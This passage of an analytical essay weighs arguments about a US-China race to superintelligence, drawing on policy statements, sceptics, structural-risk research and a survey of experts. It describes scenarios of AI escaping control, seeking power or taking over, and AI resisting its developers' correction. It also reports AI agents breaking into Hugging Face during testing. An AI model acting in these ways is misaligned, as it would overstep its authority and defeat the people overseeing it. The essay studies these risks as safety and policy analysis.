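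Amodei has since changed his mind about speed. In January 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*, he still wanted democracies to outpace autocracies, though carefully. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. By September he was calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed him, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). Altman, like Amodei, had earlier argued that a more democratic world depended on democracies building AGI first.

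They may still accept all four premises. Someone can want democracies to stay ahead and also think it is time for them to give up some of their lead.

### The American government's case

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. The administration called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). It has also promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers".

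Trump's position had changed little by late 2026. The day after Amodei's call to slow down, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews. He accepted that some regulation might be necessary, without saying what kind, and said that critics were warning of "things that won't happen". In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, to keep the United States in the lead.

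At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He also said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, but Trump uses it for AI in general and has ordered federal agencies to do the same, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). So when he says that the United States leads in superintelligence, he may only mean that it leads in AI.

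"Whoever wins AI wins" means that the leader will dominate. But much of Trump's case is about prosperity, and AI could make Americans richer even if it never let them dominate anyone. Prosperity is a good reason to develop AI but a much weaker reason to take risks to be first. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, nobody speaks of a race for GDP, because economic growth has no finishing line and countries that fall behind can catch up.

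### Getting through the uncertain years sooner

Sarah Kreps argues for speed because she worries about the uncertain period before AGI arrives. Her argument does not depend on anyone dominating or on which country comes first. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She assumes that AGI is still 15 to 30 years away, so the dangerous period could be long.

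Suppose the chance of a major war during this period is 1 per cent a year. Over 20 years, that adds up to about 18 per cent. If faster development shortened the period to 10 years and changed nothing else, the total would fall to about 10 per cent. But if it also doubled the yearly risk, the total would again be about 18 per cent. Faster development therefore reduces the total risk only if it shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk.

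Kreps wants governments and companies to be able to follow one another's progress without having to reveal their models, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power and energy developers use. She admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secretive.

Her proposal partly fits with Aschenbrenner's wish to lock down the laboratories, since a company can publish test results and still keep its model secure. But governments would have the least reason to be open in the kind of race he expects, where a few months could decide the outcome.

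### Would the winner spend its lead on safety?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a country in a race could stop when it needs to. Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if the race keeps its developers from holding it back. Racing also gives researchers less time. If it doubles the speed of progress, they have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives.

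In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, a longer lead makes the leader more careful, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but the leader takes more risks the worse it thinks losing would be. People who argue that the free world's survival is at stake encourage leaders to see losing as worse, and so to use less of their lead for safety.

The leader may not know how large its lead is. A government that believed the estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind might risk a six-month delay, but one that believed the two-month estimate would not.

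This reply is aimed at the claim Aschenbrenner adds to the four premises, that a lead improves safety. It also weakens the premise that it matters greatly who wins, because if the winner loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, whichever country built it.

### Abuse of power at home

Saying that the United States or "the democracies" would have superintelligence leaves open who would control it. It might be a president and a few officials, or the head of a company. Today, a president who wanted to stay in office after losing an election would need thousands of soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and many would refuse. If AI did their work and obeyed the president, the president could stay in office without them, even if the AI were perfectly aligned.

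On this view, it matters greatly who holds the advantage, but a democracy's victory would not be enough. Those who want democracies to win also see the danger. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone would find it difficult to resist the "terrible temptation" to use such power, and puts his hope in the American constitution. Amodei acknowledges that a victory abroad would not decide the contest between democracy and autocracy within each country. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls it "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough for such power.

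Courts, elections and a free press make it more likely that somebody will discover and stop an abuse of power, which is a good reason to prefer a democratic winner. But these checks need time and information, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a race allows little time for legislation and encourages secrecy. Measures that keep spies out of a laboratory can also keep legislators and journalists from learning what happens inside. Amodei's coalition might offer some protection that a single secret American project would not, if several governments had powerful AI of their own and could resist a government that abused it.

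### Coming first without dominating

Critics also dispute the premise that the first state to control AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI might let a state dominate rivals that had only today's models, but it might not if those rivals were just one generation behind. A large lead may also be hard to get, because each improvement tends to need more computing power and data than the last, while followers can learn from the leader's models. The leader would then have to turn its AI into military power, which could be slow if that meant building huge numbers of drones and other weapons. A rival that saw this coming might attack the leader's data centres first.

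If dominance does take a long lead, a country can't also use that part of its lead to slow down for safety. For example, if it had to be nine months ahead to dominate its rivals, a 12-month lead would leave only three months for delay.

AI that improved itself could change this, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a key uncertainty is whether such improvements would soon become too hard to find. The case for coming first is most convincing if improvements remained easy enough to find, but developers would then also have the least time to check whether each new system was safe.

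The premise that a rival is racing or will race is also disputed, particularly for China. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his essays, argues that his account of a dangerous world makes that world more likely. A Chinese official who reads that the United States means to dominate its rivals has a reason to want a faster Chinese programme, even if he did not want one before.

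## The case that the race and its dangers are overstated

Some sceptics argue that the United States and China are not racing each other to superintelligence. Some argue that armed forces compete over AI, but not hard enough to be in an arms race. Others argue that AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary laws and institutions to cope with it, however fiercely developers compete. These claims are independent. Someone might think, for example, that China is not racing but still fear that American companies will cause a disaster by racing one another. Other sceptics doubt the worst outcomes more than the race itself. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, and researchers at the think tank RAND question whether AI could kill everyone.

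### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, is the best-known critic of the idea of an AI race. In an article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent. They see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government's AI+ Initiative instead promotes the use of AI across the economy, which China wants to make less dependent on cheap exports.

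The AI+ blueprint does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors. The Chinese state also has not pooled the country's computing power, which it would probably have to do for a serious attempt at AGI. A secret project would not appear in published plans, but it would need many advanced chips, which Chinese companies are already short of.

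There is some evidence that China is racing to build AGI. In its latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, China promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to "AGI" as Americans use it, but the goal is now in a national plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

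Judging by their funding, these companies seem to be competing on a much smaller scale than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market debut, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, because Alibaba can pay for research out of its other businesses.

Chinese secrecy is harder to interpret. In 2022, China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that Chinese owners disclose less because earlier announcements led to American sanctions, and perhaps because some use smuggled chips. But a country hiding a race would also disclose less, and the paper's database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of China's estimated AI computing power.

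On balance, the Chinese government does not seem to be running a crash programme to build superintelligence. The evidence that Chinese companies are not racing to build it is weaker, and some may well be trying to overtake OpenAI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also concludes that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which he wrote with three others, traces how American technology companies have used this story, and the article in Transformer gives many of the same examples. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning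 that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response, including in a request for looser copyright rules.

Profit does not explain all the warnings of a race. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China and AGI. (The same foundation, under a new name, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) Some of those who gave the warnings were frightened of AGI and had nothing to sell. In any case, Americans' motives are little evidence of what China is doing.

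American policy on chips also fits badly with a race to superintelligence, because a government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its main rival the means to build it. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next two years. But in 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Trump later approved sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*.

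Washington might sell chips to China if it were racing for customers. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and selling chips to China helps with that. The sales are therefore good evidence against an all-out American race to superintelligence, but not against a race for customers. The November 2026 rule limiting Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad suggests that Washington has not settled on either aim.

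### Is military AI an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition over AI is not an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires the military spending of two or more countries to grow abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. The countries must also be roughly comparable in strength, with foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Military spending has historically grown by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by as much as 25.

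Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the other conditions, but he thinks they do not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research and development in the 2020 financial year, about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion in one year, seven times that estimate, to raise the budget's growth from 5 to 10 per cent on its own.

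Those figures are too old to settle the question for 2026. By a narrower count, the Pentagon's requests for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. That growth of about 31 per cent a year is well above Wallace's threshold, but $1.8 billion is only about a quarter of 1 per cent of a $700 billion budget.

The Pentagon has become more impatient since then. The 2025 AI Action Plan called for the government to buy AI faster, especially for defence. Arbel and Tokson (2026) report in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to build AI into a variety of systems. He said that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". People talk this way in an arms race, but Wallace would not count this as one unless both countries' military budgets were surging because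 of their rivalry. If the budgets surged mainly to pay for ships and missiles, the countries would be in an arms race, but AI would not be the cause.

However, Wallace's definition may be based on the wrong spending. Private companies pay for most AI development, and Scharre leaves out their spending because most of it does not go into weapons. That was reasonable in 2021, but general models such as GPT-6 Astra have since become skilled at cyberattacks, so a company that spends billions on improving a chatbot may also be funding a cyber weapon. A state could gain much military power this way with little change in its defence budget.

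Scharre calls the competition in military AI a security dilemma, and fears that it could make war too fast for people to control. Stock exchanges guard against a similar danger by halting trade when prices move too fast, but no regulator can halt a battle between states. So even if he is right about the term "arms race", most of the dangers in the earlier sections remain.

### AI as normal technology

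In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader reason for calm. They accept that AI may transform society, as electricity and the internet did, and they call all three normal technologies. They expect the change to be slow because a better model affects the economy only after somebody has turned it into a useful product, people have adopted the product, and organisations have changed how they work. For example, Narayanan says programmers could use language models more easily once companies had built code editors around them.

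If adoption is slow, a country gains little from having the best model a few months early. Rivals may catch up before people in the country's factories and ministries have learned to use it. The law professors Arbel and Tokson add that a leader often helps its rivals catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. But the release showed that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that leads last longer when they depend on factories and manufacturing skill, as with the machines that print the most advanced chips. The American lead in computing power is partly of this kind.

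Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition has to make technology dangerous. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. People who lived near a power station would suffer if it failed, so they had good reason to oppose it or demand strict rules. A country whose citizens suffer from faulty AI likewise has a reason to regulate it, whatever its rivals do. This is a good answer to the fear that every country will abandon regulation, as long as the harm stays within the country that fails to regulate. It is less reassuring about an engineered pandemic, which could start in the country with the weakest rules and kill people everywhere. It also does not cover weapons, because Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

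Narayanan and Kapoor address misuse separately in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They oppose relying on nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands, because everything then depends on one barrier. They prefer resilience, which means having many separate defences across society. For example, software repairs, monitoring and manual controls can protect a water utility. They warn that governments may be forced into harsher and less effective measures if they do not invest heavily in such defences.

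Several events of 2026 fit their view. The leading companies kept overtaking one another, and none turned a good model into lasting dominance. No cyber catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial also fits, since the disappointing results of beginners with AI suggest that a model's knowledge is hard to put into practice.

Other events fit the slow-adoption argument less well. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so the harm came before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption also gives little protection against criminals and spies, who can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. AISI's Zero Energy tests showed that AI's cyber skills improved abruptly, which gave defenders little warning.

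The Hugging Face attack also exposed gaps in ordinary regulation. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such incidents and that the European duty to report them also has important limits. It cites two other incidents from May and June, one of them a breach of an Australian government health portal, as further examples of the risk that companies will report too little. Legislators can close these gaps, and they often regulate new technologies only after accidents, but that approach works only if the early accidents are small.

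*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects more generally that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first and still become unlike those of any earlier technology. The logic is sound, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence. If AI did start improving itself rapidly, we could infer little about what came next from the slow years before. For now, the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor better on the economy than on cyberattacks.

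### How belief in a race could start one

Even if the sceptics are right that no race to superintelligence exists, people who believe in one could bring it about. Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made this point in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one, and argued that such talk could discourage cooperation and encourage developers to neglect safety.

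If American officials wrongly believed that China was racing and cut off its supply of chips, China might respond by spending more on AI, which would seem to prove the officials right. Something similar happened in the First World War, according to Scharre, when Germany developed poison gas partly because it feared French work on such weapons. Both sides' soldiers suffered more, and neither side gained much advantage.

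Parts of this cycle are already visible. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* describes how China answered American restrictions by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in advanced chips. In 2025 China summoned Nvidia over suspicions about its chips, and UTS (2025) expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency afterwards. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China.

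However, Americans have been warning of a race since 2017, and China still does not seem to have a crash programme for superintelligence, so talk alone has evidently not been enough to start one. China has responded most clearly to export controls, which their supporters would defend as a way to slow a rival that might start racing for its own reasons. The writer Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, replies that the United States could probably beat China to AGI, since "it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing". But he asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two, other than watch China catch up.

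To judge whether countries are really racing to build superintelligence, we should look at what their governments are willing to give up. Speeches are weak evidence because they require no sacrifice, and secrecy may only be a way to avoid sanctions. If the United States were racing, it would stop selling powerful chips to China, even if that reduced Nvidia's profits. If China were racing, it would probably stop its companies from publishing their best models, even though free models win users and goodwill abroad.

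China's plans favour spreading AI through factories, hospitals and public services. If the government moved scarce chips from these uses to a single project to build the most capable AI, soon after an American breakthrough and without a commercial reason, that would be the clearest sign that China was racing.

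## Would these dangers remain if AI could be controlled?

An AI race might do little harm if engineers could make AI systems reliably obey their operators. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), a companion to the same two philosophers' paper against racing, describes research on this as the main contribution that leading AI companies make to safety. Whether this research could be enough depends on how much of the danger comes from AI that disobeys people and how much comes from people using AI that obeys them.

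### Accident, misuse and structure

Discussions of AI risk often divide it into accidents and misuse. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, such as fixing a bomb to a drone that can steer itself and recognise its target. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division leaves out structural risk, in which a technology pushes people towards more dangerous choices even though it works properly and nobody misuses it.

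They illustrate this with the railways of Europe before the First World War. Armies depended on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On a well-known interpretation, this helped push governments that were mostly trying to defend themselves into a huge war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if the interpretation is right, more reliable trains would not have helped.

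We can tell the categories apart by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might have prevented the car crash, and the police might have prevented the drone attack by arresting the bomber. But one wiser general in 1914 would still have faced the same timetables and frightened neighbours. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such a situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

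An apparent accident can have structural causes. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

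Some people would not call this an accident, because it involved negligence. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, one participant placed negligent but unintended disasters between accidents and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Whatever we call it, we can judge how much control would help by asking whether the harm would still happen if the machine did what its operators wanted.

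### If every AI did what its operator intended

Suppose researchers solved the control problem completely and everyone, including armies and criminals, used the solution. Every AI system would then do exactly what its operator intended.

Deliberate attacks would remain possible, because an AI controlled by a terrorist would help carry them out. The fear of a first strike would also remain, because software that finds submarines is a greater threat when it works. A state might still start a preventive war to stop a rival from building superintelligence, and would have more to fear if it knew the rival could control the result. An obedient superintelligence would also be the ideal tool for a president or company that wanted to keep power permanently.

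If AI could be controlled, most of the harm from rushed deployment would disappear. Competition makes companies hurry, but the harm usually comes from AI doing something its developer did not want. For example, *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which disaster happens only if the winner's AI fails. If AI never failed, the risk in that model would be zero, however close the race or hostile the rivals.

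Some harm from haste would remain, because a hurried company may release a model before finishing its safeguards against criminals. Whether the model would then help a criminal depends on who controls it. A model that did exactly what its developer intended would refuse to help design a pathogen, however cleverly the user asked, while one that did exactly what the user intended would help.

An obedient AI can still make mistakes. An early-warning system could pursue exactly the goal its operators gave it and still mistake a satellite launch for a missile. False alarms would remain, and so would officers who trust the system too much. Clashes between autonomous weapons could also escalate, with each side's weapons retaliating exactly as their commanders had instructed.

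A solution also protects people only if developers use it. Uber's engineers, for example, switched off an emergency brake. If control makes AI slower to build or less attractive to customers, companies in a race have a reason to use less of it. AI could therefore escape control even after researchers had learned how to prevent this.

Weaponised AI could similarly lead to a loss of control. Dubber and Lazar expect states to deploy autonomous cyber weapons as soon as they can, even before fully testing them, and such a weapon could escape its makers' control without being superintelligent. They say AI safety researchers have neglected this danger because they focus on superintelligence, while ethicists who study military AI focus on physical weapons. Perfect control would prevent the weapon from escaping, but it would not prevent someone from using it in a deliberate attack.

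### Harm that many people cause together

AI systems can also cause harm together, even when each one does what its operator wants. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms by who is accountable. Sometimes a company's AI has a bigger or worse effect than the company expected, or the company knows about the harm and doesn't care. Sometimes criminals or states do harm on purpose. In other cases, many people create the AI and nobody is mainly responsible for the result.

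In one of their fictional stories, employers screen job applicants with an algorithm that predicts who is likely to be arrested within a year. People who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and more of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests make its predictions come true. Each employer gets the information it wanted, but together they help create the crime they were trying to avoid.

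In a larger story, companies let software manage them because it makes more money than human managers. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind and close. Automated firms in construction, freight, manufacturing and other industries then trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from anyone outside this "production web". People gradually realise that the firms are using up farmland and drinking water, but by then they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them.

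This story is partly about failed control. The software learns its goals by imitating business leaders, and in the end even the firms' directors cannot tell whether it is serving people. If the software obeyed the directors, they could order their firm to leave the farmland alone. But a firm that did this on its own would lose business to less scrupulous firms. Control would turn the problem into one like overfishing, in which everyone is better off with a limit but nobody wants to be the only one to keep it. Such problems are hard, but governments have sometimes solved them, and firms with obedient software would at least be able to follow the rules.

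### The gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. About 60 per cent of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, so companies need people to make things and to buy them. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army.

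If AI did most of this work, companies and governments could manage without most people and would have less reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Competition would drive the change, because a company that insisted on human oversight would be slower than its rivals, and a state that relied on human soldiers and officials might be weaker than its neighbours.

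Trying to solve the problem in one area can make it worse in another. If a government taxed AI companies to pay every citizen an income, this would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. For a time, people might be richer than today but have less and less say in the economy and the state. Later, AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy, until many could not afford basic necessities.

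Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence even if every AI system followed its instructions. Their argument is convincing that most people could lose influence, but less convincing that everyone could. If every AI does what its operator intends, somebody still owns the companies and commands the robots, so the most likely result is rule by a small group. Kulveit and colleagues think these owners might lose their influence too, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, and owners who slowed it down to check would lose to those who did not. But owners who no longer know what their AI is doing do not really control it, so this part of the argument seems to depend on a loss of control.

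*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. A depression or a popular revolt might interrupt that progress. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest, so a revolt might succeed only if it began early, before most people saw any need for it.

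### How control can make misuse easier

An AI that nobody can control is hard to use as a weapon. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore argue that alignment can reduce the danger of AI seizing power while increasing the danger of people misusing it. A would-be dictator could not carry out a long plan with an AI that pursued other goals. Anyone who believes a disobedient superintelligence could overpower humanity should expect an obedient one could do so for its owner.

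They do not think this follows from the meaning of "alignment", because developers could in principle align AI with everyone. An AI that took everybody's interests into account would not help some people subjugate the rest. In practice, though, many alignment techniques can make an AI serve whatever goals the person using them chooses. One such technique is constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on feedback from another model. Its inventors acknowledged that the technique makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

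How much damage somebody can do with these techniques depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to trick it with clever prompts. Retraining a model requires more access, but a small amount of retraining can undo its safety training. If a company publishes a model's parameters, or a thief steals them, outsiders can alter the model much as its designers could.

Control also comes in degrees, so developers might find a level that prevents both AI takeover and human misuse. An AI could be obedient enough not to seize power but too unreliable for a dictator's plans. But an AI could also be obedient enough to release a pathogen on request and still be likely to turn against everyone later. The outcome depends largely on whether an AI shares only its operator's present goals or adapts as those goals change. Both a dictator whose plans change and a well-meaning operator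 who discovers a mistake need an AI that adapts.

Developers could instead build an AI that refuses to harm people, whoever gives the order. If it were much more capable than humans, it might resist misuse very well. But it might also resist its developers when they tried to correct a fault in its goals. Many safety researchers want AI that people can correct, but people can also redirect such an AI to bad ends.

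This trade-off is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine only a few techniques and call the matter speculative. They also think some measures would reduce both dangers. For example, a slower race would give developers more time to align AI and governments more time to keep it away from people who would abuse it.

### Why control might matter most

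Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it hardly matters who builds superintelligence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers cannot choose an AI's goals with present methods. They also argue that very few possible goals include human welfare, and that intelligence does not make a machine kind. Because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, they think a superintelligence would have both a reason to take over and the ability to do so.

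If they are right, we are very unlikely to achieve perfect control of AI in time. No president could abuse an obedient superintelligence, because nobody would have one, and people in the country that won the race would die along with everyone else. Rendall and colleagues make a milder version of this point. They accept that a state with superintelligence might rule all the others, but warn that a superintelligence that escaped control might rule instead. The race would still matter, mainly because it leaves less time to solve the control problem. Preventive war would also remain a danger, since a government that expected a rival's AI to kill everyone would have an even stronger reason to bomb it.

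Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who doubts that AI would seek extreme power. He argues that a moderate amount might serve its goals just as well, and that trying to overpower humanity would have drawbacks. They reply that some goals, such as maximising pleasure, have no natural limit, and that the drawbacks of a takeover might be very small for a far superior AI. Another objection is that training may produce a collection of habits instead of one overriding goal. They answer that an AI with such habits could probably still plan, and so could work out that power would be useful.

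Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the argument for a takeover credible but not established. They accept that laws and institutions could do little once somebody had released a sufficiently powerful AI with the goal of disempowering humanity, a point that strongly favours Yudkowsky and Soares.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much less relevant to the years before superintelligence. Nuclear weapons already exist, and panic over a first strike could start a war that kills 100 million people before superintelligence is built. An engineered pandemic could do the same. These dangers are secondary only if superintelligence arrives before they cause a catastrophe.

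Another argument for the importance of control is that controlled AI could help to prevent war. Rendall and colleagues, who also discuss the dangers, suggest that rapid economic growth might ease tensions and leave countries with less to fight over. AI might also let countries make binding commitments, including a leading state's promise not to abuse its lead. For example, two states might put one AI system in charge of the largest data centres in both countries, with instructions to shut down those of whichever state broke an agreement. If the weaker state trusted this arrangement, it would have less reason to attack.

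But an AI that always did what its operator intended could not hold that operator to an agreement, because the operator could tell it to stop. To enforce an agreement, the AI would have to keep enforcing it after one side had changed its mind, and both sides would have to be sure that it would. Making AI obey its owner is therefore not enough for this kind of peace. Rendall and colleagues also note that binding commitments could help states coerce one another, since a threat is more frightening if the state making it cannot back down.

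### How researchers divided the risk in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers to compare the likelihood of several of these dangers. For their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), they contacted 135 people, mostly at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category.

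Three of the scenarios involved AI with the wrong goals. In one, a single hostile system quickly became able to dominate the world. In another, many systems sought influence and eventually left humans extinct or powerless. In the third, AI pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about, and humanity permanently lost some of its influence. The other two scenarios were a war that AI made worse and deliberate misuse of AI.

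The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for "other". The mean for each was between 15 and 18 per cent, so on average respondents gave war and misuse together about a third of the total. The median respondent gave the three scenarios about wrong goals a combined 50 per cent.

Respondents disagreed a lot, which these figures don't show. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more, but 96 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

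The survey records what one small community thought two years before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of how likely the scenarios are now. People who choose to work on AI safety may worry more about AI's goals than nuclear strategists would. The survey's creators acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped, so some respondents may have put the same catastrophe in different categories. The question covered only existential catastrophes, so it excluded any war from which humanity recovered.

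### Adding up the risks

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that weakens society until it collapses, and a gradual transfer of power to aligned AI. They argue that alignment alone would prevent only the takeover, although aligned AI might help people deal with the others. They also say that the five "rest on substantively different assumptions", so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest.

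This is truer of some risks than others. Their accounts of misuse and preventive war both assume that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, world domination is much less likely. A war to prevent it is also much less likely, at least if leaders believe him. The account of misuse also assumes, like the account of takeover, that AI could overpower humanity. Neither assumption has to hold for a slow collapse or a gradual transfer of power, but institutions would have to fail to adapt.

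Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that all five risks assume great progress in AI. They add that some may be less likely to occur together than separately. For example, if we learned that a takeover by misaligned AI was unrealistic, we might have to raise our estimate of the risk of misuse.

If each of the five catastrophes has a 5 per cent chance of happening and they are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23 per cent. But they are not independent if they share a cause, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes all of them more likely. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a race, and a race raises the chance of each catastrophe from 1 to 9 per cent. Each still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 38 per cent with a race and 5 per cent without, or 21 per cent overall.

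A shared cause lowers the total because catastrophes that happen together count only once. The effect is small in that example but can be much larger:

| How the five 5% risks are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 25% |
| They are independent | 23% |
| There is a 50% chance of a race, which raises each risk from 1% to 9% | 21% |
| There is a 10% chance of a race, which raises each risk from 0% to 50% | 10% |

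A shared cause can change how people should reduce the total risk, even when it hardly changes the total itself. In the example with an even chance of a race, preventing the race would cut the total from 21 to 5 per cent. Perfect control would cut it only to 18 per cent if it removed the risk of takeover but did not prevent the race. If control also doubled the risk of misuse, the total would be about 22 per cent, slightly higher than without control.

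These numbers are invented, and the comparison depends on treating the five risks as equally likely. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the risk of takeover far higher. If it were 50 per cent, and the other four were independent risks of 5 per cent each, the total risk would be 59 per cent, and perfect control would cut it to 19 per cent. Someone could therefore agree that four of the five dangers would remain if AI could be controlled, and still think solving the control problem was more urgent than dealing with all four.

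## Do developers and armed forces give up safety when they compete?

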